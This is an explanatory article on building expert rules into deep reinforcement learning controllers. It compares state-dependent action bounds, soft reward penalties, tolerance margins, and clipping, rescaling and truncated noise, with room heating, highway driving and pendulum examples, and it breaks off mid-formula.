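# Expert Knowledge in Deep Reinforcement Learning: State-Dependent Action Bounds and Soft Penalties Compared

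## How a learning controller works and where expert rules can enter

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each one, and adjusts its behavior to collect higher scores over time. Deep RL stores that behavior in neural networks. These usually start with random weights, so a new agent's behavior doesn't reflect even basic facts about the system, such as that a radiator warms a room.

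Engineers usually know a good deal about the system, including rules such as not heating a room that is already at 26 °C. There are two simple ways to give an agent such a rule. State-dependent action bounds narrow the range of allowed actions according to the current situation. Soft penalties let the agent break the rule but reduce its reward when it does. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on room temperature control, which makes a good running example.

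### The room as a learning problem

The room is a bedroom in NEST, a research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland, with water-fed heating and cooling panels in the ceiling. *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022), a companion paper by the same four authors, describes the set-up in detail. In the heating season, the temperature should stay within a comfort band of 21 to 24 °C during the day. Between 8 pm and 8 am, the lower limit rises to 23 °C.

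Every 15 minutes the agent reads the state, which is everything it can observe: the temperatures of this room and its neighbor, the outdoor temperature and sunshine, the time and date, the current comfort band, and the last three hours of temperatures and weather. It then picks an action, a number between −1 and 1. In the heating season −1 means off, 1 means full power and 0 means half power. (In the cooling season −1 is full cooling and 1 is off.) The agent receives a score for each step, the reward:

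r = −max(L − T, T − U, 0) − αE

Here T is the room temperature, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the band, E is the energy used and α is a weight. Inside the band the first term is zero, so only energy use lowers the reward. The companion paper sets the weight so that using 1 kW lowers the reward as much as being half a degree outside the band. At 25 °C, the reward is therefore −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 with 1 kW of heating and −1 with the heating off. At 22 °C with the heating off, it is 0, the highest possible reward.

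An agent that maximized only the next reward would do badly, because heating costs energy now and warms the room later. RL algorithms instead maximize the discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With a typical value of 0.99, a reward two hours away counts for 92% of its full value and a reward a day away for 38%. That makes it worthwhile to use energy in the early evening so that the room reaches 23 °C by 8 pm. In the companion paper, Di Natale and colleagues found that trained agents do preheat, while simple on-off controllers react only after the band has changed.

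### Actor, critic and the data they learn from

A policy maps states to actions. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates Q-values. The room agents derive from a design in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015). The design repeats four steps.

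1. The actor proposes an action for the current state, and the algorithm adds a small random number to it. This exploration noise makes the agent try actions near the one it currently rates best.
2. The agent executes the result and saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and trains the critic. For each stored step it moves the estimate Q(s, a) closer to r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of carrying on from the next state s′ with the policy π.
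4. It then adjusts the actor's weights in whatever direction raises Q(s, π(s)), the critic's estimate for the actor's own proposal.

In step 4, the actor learns from the slope of the critic, not directly from the reward. The slope shows whether a little more heating would raise or lower the estimated return. A rule placed in the reward therefore changes behavior only after the critic has learned its effect on the return, while a rule placed in the actor's training affects the actor directly.

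Three algorithms of this family recur in the research on expert rules. TD3, by Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, is the one the room agents use; it counters the critic's tendency to overestimate by training two critics and taking the lower value, updating the actor less often, and adding noise to the actions the critics evaluate in their targets. SAC, by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trains a policy that picks actions at random from a learned distribution, and it maximizes the reward plus the randomness of that distribution, so that the agent keeps exploring. PPO, by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, keeps no replay buffer: it collects fresh data with the current policy, makes several training passes over them, and removes the incentive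 to change the probability of any action by more than a set ratio in one round. (PPO's inventors call that last step clipping, but it has nothing to do with clipping an action to its bounds.)

### Why an untrained agent overheats the room

Before training, the actor's weights are random, so it has not learned to heat less when the temperature is high. Its output hardly varies with the state, and an output near the middle of the range means half power. Di Natale and colleagues plotted three winter days under an untrained conventional agent, which heated at roughly constant power until the temperature rose above the chart's range. Exploration noise does not correct this because it averages out to zero.

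The agent can correct this only through learning. The replay buffer has to collect enough examples of hot rooms with low rewards, the critic has to attribute those rewards to the heating rather than the afternoon sun, and the actor has to shift toward actions the critic values more highly. Rooms warm and cool slowly, so an action's effects take hours to appear, and a real building provides only one winter of data a year.

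In the companion paper, the ten agents that Di Natale and colleagues trained in simulation needed 35 to 40 rounds of 5,000 steps to match two standard on-off controllers. At 15 minutes a step, that is between five and six years. Some agents got much worse for a few rounds before recovering, which in a real bedroom would mean months of discomfort. The paper on expert rules gives a far smaller figure for the same milestone, roughly 200 days for conventional agents. One possible reason for the gap is that the rules paper tests its agents after every simulated day and counts the days to a single reward level, while the companion paper tests every 52 days and describes when the learning curves as a whole catch up. Even 200 days is longer than a heating season, though, and matching an on-off controller is a low bar. The agent that the rules paper uses as its reference for good performance trained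 for 125,000 simulated days, or about 340 years.

Training in a real room would take too long, so the agents learned in a simulator built from about three years of measurements in the apartment. The simulator is a neural network with a separate linear part that guarantees that heating always raises the temperature. Without that guarantee, an agent could learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

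Newer work has reduced the problem but not solved it. According to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), RL still needs years of interaction with a building to control it well, or 6 to 12 months if it also learns a model of the building and generates extra training data from it. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran RL in a house alongside model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model. They estimate that RL would take about a third less engineering effort in the next house, but they had difficulty giving the agent a safe starting policy. Ali (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describes a heating controller whose RL agent learns continuously from the building's own data, without a simulator. A rule against heating a hot room is most useful to such an agent in its first weeks,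 when it has learned little.

### Limits on the state, limits on the action

The comfort band is a limit on the state, while "Do not heat at 26 °C" is a limit on the action that applies only in certain states. The controller can always obey a limit on the action because it sets the action. It can't always keep the temperature within the comfort band, because the sun, the weather and the people inside also affect the temperature. In the companion paper, some test runs begin outside the band because the recorded data do, and the authors subtract the resulting unavoidable penalties before they compare controllers.

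Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call a system safe if, from any permitted starting point, its state never enters the unsafe set. Proving this for the whole future takes some knowledge of how actions change the state. Di Natale and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their rules constrain only the current action, keeping it between a lower and an upper bound that a short formula can supply.

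Limits also differ in strictness. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint permits violations and adds a cost that grows with them. They note that in practice limits on actions are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. In the room, the combinations look like this:

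| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the state | The temperature never leaves 21 to 24 °C. | Each degree outside the band lowers the reward. |
| Limit on the action | At 26 °C the heating stays off, whatever the actor proposes. | At 26 °C the agent may heat, at a price. |

The reward formula already includes a soft limit on temperature (the upper right cell), so every agent in the study has one, with or without an expert rule. Its strength depends on the weights. When Di Natale and colleagues multiplied the weight on energy by eight, the agent settled on using no energy, which left the indoor temperature dependent on the weather. With energy weights from one sixteenth of the original to twice the original, the agents still came close to the best achievable trade-off, so in this task the soft limit is not especially sensitive to the exact weight.

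The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that most research on safe RL uses soft constraints, which require no explicit model of the system because the agent learns about safety from experience. The drawback is that the agent may explore every action and state, including harmful ones.

### Three places where a rule can enter

Expert rules can enter most directly through the set of allowed actions. Every agent in the room study already has a fixed range from −1 to 1. State-dependent action bounds replace it with a lowest and a highest action computed from the current temperature, so that in a room well above 24 °C the highest allowed action drops to −1. The proposed action, which the actor outputs, can then differ from the executed action, which reaches the heating system. Where the agent picks from a finite list of actions, a mask can restrict the choice instead. This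 function marks each action 1 or 0 depending on the current state, and the agent chooses among those marked 1. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) argues that masks had previously been used only to exclude invalid actions, but can equally well encode an expert's rules of thumb. For example, a mask could rule out heating a hot room, which is possible but a bad idea.

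A rule can also enter through the actor's loss, which training minimizes. This loss is ordinarily −Q(s, π(s)), so a smaller loss means a higher estimated return. Di Natale and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2)(π(s) − a)², where a is the executed action and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the actor proposes 0.4 in a room where the bounds allow only −1, the gap is 1.4 and the penalty is 0.98λ. The penalty pulls the actor toward proposals within the bounds, but it doesn't block any action by itself, and it needs the bounds to define the executed action. The reward is unchanged, so the critic still estimates the true return.

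The last option is to put the rule in the reward. The designer subtracts something whenever the agent breaks the rule, the critic learns to expect the deduction, and the actor learns from the critic. A bonus can work the same way. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) writes the expert's constraints as logical formulas, uses a learned model to predict the next state, and adds 1 to the reward if the prediction satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Rewards are easy to edit and any RL algorithm can use them, but their effect is delayed. Bounds stop the heating on the first hot afternoon, while a penalty on its own has no effect until the agent has broken the rule often enough for the critic to learn to expect the deduction. Unlike bounds, however, a penalty still lets the agent discover that breaking the rule sometimes leads to a higher total reward.

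Learning from demonstrations also uses expert knowledge, but it needs an expert policy or a record of one in use. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2021) had a human perform the driving task, fitted an imitation policy to the recorded states and actions, and kept the agent close to that policy. A rule about hot rooms needs no such data, and an engineer can write it without knowing how to run the heating well at other times.

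## Turning an expert rule into action bounds with a tolerance margin

Before a computer can apply a rule like "do not heat a room that is already too warm", someone has to decide at what temperature the room counts as too warm, and whether the heating must then stop at once or may fade out. Di Natale and colleagues settle both questions with two numbers. The start margin m is how far the temperature may pass a comfort limit before the bounds begin to tighten. The full-constraint margin n is how far past the limit the temperature must be before the rule fully determines the action.

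### The bounds for the room

At every step, two formulas turn the current temperature T into a highest and a lowest allowed action:

a_max = 1 − 2 · clip( (T − (U + m)) / (n − m), 0, 1 )²

a_min = 2 · clip( ((L − m) − T) / (n − m), 0, 1 )² − 1

U and L are the ends of the comfort band, as in the reward. The value of clip(x, 0, 1) is x if x lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

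In the upper bound, T − (U + m) is how many degrees the room is above the point where tightening starts. Dividing by n − m turns this into a fraction x, which is 0 at m degrees past the limit and 1 at n degrees past it. Squaring x makes the bound tighten slowly at first and quickly later. The rest of the formula converts the result to the action scale, so the bound falls from 1 (no restriction) to −1 (only the lowest action remains).

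In the heating season, an action a uses a fraction (a + 1)/2 of full power, so the upper bound limits this fraction to 1 − x². With an upper limit of 24 °C, m = 0.25 and n = 0.5, a room at 24.375 °C is halfway between the two margins, so x = 0.5. Then a_max = 1 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and the agent may use up to 75% of full power. At 24.45 °C, x = 0.8 and a_max = −0.28, so the agent may use up to 36%. The table compares these margins with a wider pair, m = 0 and n = 1.

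| Room temperature | Permitted power, m = 0.25, n = 0.5 | Permitted power, m = 0, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.00 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 24.25 °C | 100% | 94% |
| 24.375 °C | 75% | 86% |
| 24.45 °C | 36% | 80% |
| 24.50 °C | 0% | 75% |
| 24.75 °C | 0% | 44% |
| 25.00 °C | 0% | 0% |

The wider pair starts at a lower temperature and is slightly stricter up to 24.33 °C, where both allow 89%. Above that temperature, the narrow pair is much stricter.

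The lower bound mirrors the upper one. With a lower limit of 21 °C and the narrow margins, the agent may leave the heating off down to 20.75 °C, but must use at least 25% of full power at 20.625 °C and all of it at 20.5 °C. In the cooling season, when −1 means full cooling, the same formulas require full cooling when the room is n degrees too warm and forbid cooling when it is n degrees too cold. The upper bound can therefore force the agent to cool in summer, whereas in winter it only forbids heating.

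The upper bound changes only when the room temperature is above the band, and the lower bound changes only when it is below, so the agent always has at least one action available.

Both bounds follow the band when it changes. At 7:45 pm in winter, a room at 22.4 °C is well inside the daytime band, and the agent may choose any action. At 8 pm the lower limit jumps to 23 °C, and the room is 0.6 °C too cold. With n = 0.5 the rule then requires full power, and with m = 0 and n = 1 it requires at least 36%. Neither pair makes the agent preheat the room, so it still has to learn to do that from the reward.

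### What each margin controls

The upper and lower bounds change the agent's proposed action only when it falls outside them. At 24.45 °C under the narrow margins, an agent that proposes 30% power gets 30%, while one that proposes 60% gets 36%, the upper bound.

An untrained agent, with its steady half power, shows how much each margin contributes. It meets the ceiling when the permitted share falls to 50%, which happens at x² = 0.5, or x ≈ 0.71. Solving for the temperature gives

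T = U + 0.29m + 0.71n

The ceiling starts to limit this agent at 24.43 °C with the narrow margins and at 24.71 °C with the wide ones. Changing n by a tenth of a degree shifts this temperature more than twice as far as changing m by the same amount. That fits the training results of Di Natale and colleagues, in which n clearly affected learning speed and m had little effect.

The margin m is the largest violation that the engineer is willing to leave entirely to the agent, and n is the violation beyond which the agent has no control over the action. Di Natale and colleagues tried eight pairs. They set n to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 °C, and combined each value with m = 0 and with an m between half and four fifths of n.

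### Why a gradual bound differs from a switch

The paper allows any pair with n ≥ m ≥ 0, but the formulas divide by zero at n = m. As n approaches m, the ramp between them gets steeper and the bound approaches an on-off switch, which allows every action up to U + m and turns the heating off above it. An engineer who wants an exact switch has to program n = m as a separate case. The pair m = 0.075 and n = 0.1 is close to a switch, with a ramp only 0.025 °C wide.

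Suppose an agent always proposes full power, and the room needs 36% of full power to hold its temperature. With a switch at 24.5 °C, the heating runs at 100%, switches off, and comes back on when the room has cooled a little. With the ramp from 24.25 to 24.5 °C, the room can settle at 24.45 °C, where the permitted power replaces the heat it loses.

This is idealized, because the agent acts only every 15 minutes and the temperature can cross a narrow ramp between two readings. Di Natale and colleagues saw the heating power oscillate under their gradual bounds, mainly around noon, when the sun pushed the temperature into and out of the restricted range.

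A bound can also limit the jumps directly. In Ali's hotel cooling controller, each valve command must stay within 10 percentage points of the last one carried out. If the valve is 40% open, the agent can choose any opening from 30% to 50%. Commands come every five minutes, so fully opening a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes. This, too, is a state-dependent action bound if the state includes the previous command. It prevents abrupt switching but not a slow drift in the wrong direction. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its commands without carrying them out.

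### Margins that begin after the limit

Since m cannot be negative, both of the room's margins lie outside the comfort band. At exactly 24 °C the agent may heat at full power, whatever the values of m and n. With m = 0.25, the upper bound has no effect until the room is above 24.25 °C, when the discomfort penalty has already reached 0.25 points per step. The bounds limit how much the agent can worsen a violation that has begun. The agent must still learn from the reward to prevent violations, and sunshine can prolong them even with the heating off.

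This design is reasonable for a bedroom because half a degree too much is a small discomfort, and the agent keeps its full freedom inside the band, where it has to find the best trade-off between comfort and energy. Conventional building controllers work in a similar way. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, compare their agents with a rule-based controller for eight houses in Morocco. In occupied hours, that controller adjusts the heating or cooling only when a zone is more than 0.5 °C outside a band of 20 to 26 °C. In the terms used here, it is a switch with m = n = 0.5.

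An engineer can make the bounds act earlier by giving the formulas a narrower band than the one in the reward. With an upper limit of 23.5 °C in the bounds, m = 0.25 and n = 0.5, the permitted power starts to fall at 23.75 °C and reaches zero at 24 °C. The night band is only 1 °C wide, which leaves little room for this. If the rules took full effect half a degree before each limit, they would require both full heating and no heating at 23.5 °C.

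### Margins that begin before the limit

*Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, 2022) describes an agent that drives on a simulated three-lane highway with a speed limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h). To prevent collisions, the agent has a bound that tightens while the car ahead is still far away. Its two actions are a desired speed and a desired sideways position, which lower-level controllers then track.

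The speed bound follows from braking distances. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration b travels v²/2b before it stops. Suppose the agent's car drives at speed v_F, a distance Δx behind a car with speed v_L. If both brake as hard as they can, the gap between them after they stop is

Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b

De Cooman and colleagues require both this final gap and the present gap Δx to be larger than a minimum safe distance, Δx_safe. Checking these two moments is enough because the authors assume the same b for both cars. While both brake, the difference between their speeds stays constant, so the gap either shrinks all the way to standstill or grows all the way. It can't dip in between. Setting the final gap equal to Δx_safe and solving for v_F gives the highest allowed speed:

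v_max = √( v_L² + 2b(Δx − Δx_safe) )

With b = 5 m/s², a safe distance of 10 m and a car ahead at 20 m/s, the bound at a gap of 60 m is √(400 + 500) = 30 m/s. The agent's car would then need 90 m to stop and the other car 40 m, which leaves 60 + 40 − 90 = 10 m between them, the safe distance. At a gap of 30 m the bound is 24.5 m/s, and at 10 m it is 20 m/s, the speed of the car ahead. At 5 m it drops to 18.7 m/s, so the agent has to fall back. If the car ahead is standing still 5 m away, the number under the root is negative, so a program would need an extra line to set the bound to zero.

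The distance at which this bound takes effect depends on the speed of the car ahead. With the same values, the bound drops below the speed limit at 37.5 m behind a car traveling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind one traveling at 20 m/s and 100 m behind a stationary one. A fixed margin in meters would be too short for a stationary queue or needlessly long in flowing traffic.

The bound has a similar shape to the room's ramp. Behind a stationary car, the permitted speed is still 71% of the limit halfway between the 100 m and 10 m marks, so most of the reduction comes in the second half. The car's curve follows from the physics of braking, whereas the square in the room's ramp is a design choice.

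Acting early requires more knowledge than waiting for the violation, which in the room example takes only a thermometer. In the car example, the engineer has to know the braking power of both cars and measure the gap and the other car's speed. De Cooman and colleagues also assume that the following car reacts instantly. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 m during a one-second delay, three times the safe distance in this example.

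Because several cars can matter at once on the highway, the program computes the speed bound for every visible car ahead that overlaps sideways with the agent's car, and takes the lowest. It applies the same braking test to sideways positions, treating the agent's car as the follower of cars in front and the leader of cars behind. Of the positions that pass, it keeps the nearest and largest continuous interval. A lane therefore stays open if a faster car is pulling away in it, but closes if a slower car is just ahead. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) applies these safety measures to an agent that chooses whole maneuvers, such as a lane change, instead of a speed and a position.

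### Rules for a pendulum and a lunar lander

De Cooman and colleagues also wrote bounds for two standard test problems. In one, the agent must swing up a pendulum and balance it, using a torque between −2 and 2. The first set of rules applies only near the upright position, where the sine of the angle is below 0.3 (about 17°). If the pendulum moves too fast there, the agent must brake with a torque of at least 1.9. If it moves slowly, the agent must push it back toward the top, with a minimum torque that grows from 0 at the upright position to 1.9 at the edge of the zone.

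These bounds no longer apply beyond the edge, because the agent needs its full freedom to swing the pendulum up. In the room, by contrast, the bounds force the agent's action far from the target and leave it free nearby. A second set of rules keeps the pendulum away from its right-hand side. These rules take effect about 17° before the pendulum crosses to that side, so their margin lies before the limit.

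The lunar lander rules are mostly switches. When the craft descends faster than a threshold of 0.2, the lower bound for the main engine jumps from −1 to 0.01. The engine cannot run below half power, so an action of 0.01 already means 50.5% power. Raising the bound gradually would therefore make little difference here.

If the craft tilts by more than 0.2 radians and isn't already turning back fast enough, another rule switches on the side engine that rights it, at 51% power or more. The printed formula for this rule gives −1 as the normal upper bound for the side engines, which seems to be a misprint and should almost certainly be 1. An upper bound of −1 would force the right engine to full power whenever the craft is level, and would lie below the lower bound of 0.51 when the craft tilts left.

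### Choosing the size of a margin

In all these examples the designers picked the thresholds by hand, as designers of recent building controllers still do. Ali puts the tolerance in a penalty instead of a bound. The hotel agent receives no comfort penalty while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target, and the penalty reaches its maximum when the difference is 2 °C. These two numbers play the same roles as m and n, except that the agent can still choose to accept the penalty.

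Most research from 2025 and 2026 on setting margins systematically concerns margins before a limit. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes the trade-off for model predictive control, where such margins are called back-off parameters. If they are too small, the system may still break its real limits too often, and if they are too large, the controller becomes overly cautious. The paper chooses their size with a validation procedure that gives a probability of staying within the limits.

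One way to set the margin is to measure the error in the controller's predictions. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The minimum gap is 3 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Before each action, a simple vehicle model predicts the next state. The paper measures the model's error on 500 simulated steps and takes the value that about 90% of the errors stay below, roughly 9 cm of gap. The predicted gap must then exceed the minimum by this margin.

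With everything else unchanged, this small margin raised the share of safe episodes from 83.0% to 87.6%. Updating the margin during the drive was not clearly better than using a well-chosen fixed one. In a separate test with 180 episodes, 162 were safe with the fixed margin and 158 with the updated margin, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a circular problem with margins measured from data. The margin changes the controller's behavior, which changes the data that the margin depends on. The paper constructs an example in which a margin that fits the old data no longer keeps the system safe once the controller uses it. Similarly, a room's overshoot measured under a simple on-off controller might not match its overshoot under an agent that heats hard before 8 pm.

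*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) avoids the problem by testing margins while the controller runs. The method starts with a large margin known to be safe. At each step, it records how much closer to the limit the system came than the model predicted, and compares this with a list of smaller candidate margins. Each candidate has a score that starts at 1.

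In their worked example, the designer accepts a 10% risk that the error exceeds the margin at any step. The score grows by 5% whenever the error stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45% otherwise. A score of 20 certifies the candidate, with at most a 5% chance of certifying one whose risk was never below 10%. Reaching that score takes 62 steps in a row within the margin, or 15.5 hours for a controller that acts every 15 minutes. Each step outside the margin cancels the growth from about twelve steps within it.

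The certificate describes the past, so the method adds a buffer in case the risk rises later. The method also depends on having a safe margin at the start. Trakas and colleagues tested it on simulated robots steering through corridors and mazes.

Ziadi and colleagues derive a margin for room temperature from a trained policy. They estimate how strongly the policy and the building respond to small changes, and how far any possible state can be from one in their data. From these estimates they compute a margin of about 1 °C. They argue that if all the recorded temperatures stay that far inside the comfort band, no state in between can lead out of it, and they report that their policy passes this test. Yet in a simulated year under the same policy, at least one zone was outside the band in 15.4% of the time steps. This is hard to reconcile with that guarantee, so their margin is not a safe guide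 for other buildings.

Some systems adjust the margin to the circumstances. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a distance that is adequate in sparse traffic may be unsafe in dense traffic. The method gives the driving agent a total risk budget for the trip and sets the threshold for each action by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the agent has used 8 after 50 steps, it falls to 2/50 = 0.04, and dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. In simulation, collisions fell sharply compared with an agent that had no safety filter, but this doesn't show that a changing threshold works better than a fixed one.

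A margin that is too strict can also ruin learning. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a filter that limits how much of the remaining distance to the unsafe region a simulated walking robot may use up in one step. When this setting was tightened to 0.7, the filter overrode the actor in 85% of steps and the robot failed to learn to walk properly. At 0.5, the motors were usually too weak to satisfy the filter, so it intervened effectively in only 6.2% of steps. The robot learned to move fast, but with an 84.5% violation rate. All the settings had looked safe early in training because the robot was not yet moving fast enough to cause violations.

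The room bounds can't fail the way the 0.5 setting did, because they always leave an action the heating system can carry out. But they could still override the agent most of the time if an engineer moved them far enough into the comfort band.

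## Enforcing the bounds by clipping, rescaling or masking

Once a rule has set the lowest and highest allowed actions, the program must keep the agent's actions between them. Suppose the allowed range is −1 to 0.5 and the actor outputs 0.8. Clipping gives 0.5, the nearest allowed action. Rescaling maps the full range, −1 to 1, linearly onto the allowed range, which turns 0.8 into 0.35. A third option is to change the distribution from which the agent draws its actions so that forbidden actions have zero probability.

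### Clipping

Di Natale and colleagues use clipping. During training, the executed action is

a = clip(π(s) + ε, a_min(s), a_max(s))

Here π(s) is the actor's output and ε is the exploration noise, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on zero.

The program has to add the noise before it clips the action. In a room at 24.375 °C with the narrow margins, the highest allowed action is 0.5. If the actor outputs 0.4 and the noise adds 0.3, the program clips the sum of 0.7 and the agent executes 0.5. If the program clipped first, the agent would execute 0.7 and break the rule. After training the noise is zero, but the program keeps clipping, so the rule also holds in use. The replay buffer stores the executed action, so the critic learns the value of what the heating system did.

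Clipping makes exploration lopsided near a bound. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) shows that clipping leaves the probabilities between the bounds unchanged and moves all the probability beyond each bound onto the bound itself. With an actor output of 0.4, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0.5, the agent executes exactly 0.5 about 31% of the time. Proposed actions of 0.6 and 0.9 are both executed as 0.5, which can leave the actor without a useful training signal.

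PPO and similar algorithms train a random policy using the probabilities of the actions it tried, so they need a way to handle clipped actions. Most programs optimize the policy as if there were no clipping, according to *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018). Fujita and Maeda's formula accounts for the clipping, and they prove that it is correct on average and less noisy than the usual one. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on legged robots and skateboarding, warns of a feedback loop. If training pushes a Gaussian policy beyond the valid range, the policy also becomes more random, so it proposes even more actions outside the range. A Beta distribution avoids this because it only produces values within fixed limits.

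### Rescaling

De Cooman and colleagues let the actor choose a number x between −1 and 1 in every state, and then stretch or shrink that range to fit the current bounds. The simplest way is linear:

a = a_min + (a_max − a_min)(x + 1)/2

When a room is too warm in winter, rescaling multiplies the share of heating power the agent requests by the share the bound permits. If the agent requests 50% and the bound permits 75%, the heating runs at 37.5%, whereas clipping would leave it at 50%. With rescaling, an untrained agent that steadily requests half power would start to heat less when the ramp begins at 24.25 °C. With clipping, the bound would not affect it until 24.43 °C.

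With linear rescaling, an output of 0 means the middle of whatever range is currently allowed. In some systems it helps if one output always means the same action, such as a torque that keeps a machine near its balance point. De Cooman and colleagues call this fixed action an anchor point. If the output 0 should always give the anchor a₀, the piecewise linear function is

a = a₀ + (a_max − a₀)x for x ≥ 0, and a = a₀ + (a₀ − a_min)x for x < 0

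This function has a kink at the anchor. The hyperbolic function passes through the same three points smoothly:

a = a₀ + 2(a_max − a₀)(a₀ − a_min)x / [(a_max − a_min) − (a_max + a_min − 2a₀)x]

The table shows the results for bounds of −2 and 5 and an anchor of 0.

| Actor output | Linear | Piecewise linear | Hyperbolic | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.18 | −0.5 |
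| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.82 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Clipping changes none of these outputs because they all lie within the bounds. An actor limited to −1 to 1 could therefore never reach 5, so under clipping the actor's range has to cover every action it might need.

Here, the hyperbolic function makes the action about six times as sensitive to small changes in the output near the upper bound as near the lower bound.

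An anchor only works if it lies within the bounds in every state. No action meets this condition for the room, because in winter the rule forces the action to −1 when the room is far too warm and to 1 when it is far too cold. The pendulum and lunar lander rules don't meet it either. For example, the range for the lander's side engines is 0.51 to 1 when the craft tilts left and −1 to −0.51 when it tilts right. With an anchor of 0 and a range of 0.51 to 1, the hyperbolic formula divides by zero at an output of about 0.32.

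De Cooman and colleagues nevertheless compared all three functions on these two problems, and found no significant differences on the pendulum. On the lander, agents with the linear and piecewise linear functions learned faster than an agent without bounds, while the hyperbolic function gave only an early advantage. Since no fixed anchor fits either set of rules, these tests are weak evidence of how the anchored functions perform where an anchor exists.

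#### Noise that stays within the range

Exploration noise could push x outside the range −1 to 1. De Cooman and colleagues prevent this with a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at −1 and 1 and scaled up so that its total probability is still 1. Truncation spreads the probability from the tails over the whole range, whereas clipping piles it up at the ends. The noise shrinks with the allowed range because the program adds it before rescaling. With bounds of −1 and 0.5, a noise of 0.1 changes the executed action by 0.075.

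TD3 needs no other change because it adds its noise from outside. SAC also has to calculate how each random action would shift if the network's weights changed. The usual method writes the action as a mean plus scaled noise, which doesn't work for a truncated Gaussian, so the authors use a more general technique called implicit reparameterization. SAC's inventors offer a simpler alternative, which draws from an ordinary Gaussian and passes the result through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. After training, the agent drops the noise and rescales the actor's output directly.

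#### Why rescaling preserves the decision problem

In this design the replay buffer stores x rather than the executed action, so the rescaling is effectively part of the agent's environment. De Cooman and colleagues argue that this leaves the decision problem intact. Each rescaling function is one-to-one, so every action in the original problem corresponds to exactly one value of x. Rescaling relabels the actions, and limiting x to the range −1 to 1 then removes those outside the bounds.

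In the paper's example, the original actions range from 0 to 1. In one state the bounds are 0.2 and 1, so an action of 0.4 gets the label −0.5 and a forbidden action of 0 gets the label −1.5. In another state the bounds are 0.4 and 0.8. One transition from that state requires an action between 0 and 0.4, so the agent can now trigger it only with an action of exactly 0.4. The paper's term for this is pruning. The best policy for the relabeled problem, translated back to the original actions, is the best policy that obeys the bounds, so any loss of performance at the optimum comes from the bounds and not from the rescaling.

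The argument holds only if the allowed range contains more than one action. When a room is n degrees past its limit, the range shrinks to a single action, so every value of x gives the same result and the function is no longer one-to-one.

A second drawback is that the agent has to learn how the meaning of the labels changes with the state. On the pendulum, bounds that helped with balancing gave higher rewards early on but did not shorten training. De Cooman and colleagues attribute this to the time the agent needs to learn how the bounds affect its outputs. Di Natale and colleagues similarly object that bounds placed in the environment do not necessarily speed up learning. If the rescaling function is differentiable, the program could instead store the executed action and treat the rescaling as the actor's last layer. De Cooman and colleagues leave this option for future work.

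#### Rescaling against clipping

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, compare clipping with a smooth form of rescaling on simulated robots. Each joint may change its command by only a limited amount per step, much like the valve in Ali's hotel controller. Their formula for each joint is

a = a_prev + R · x/√(1 + x²)

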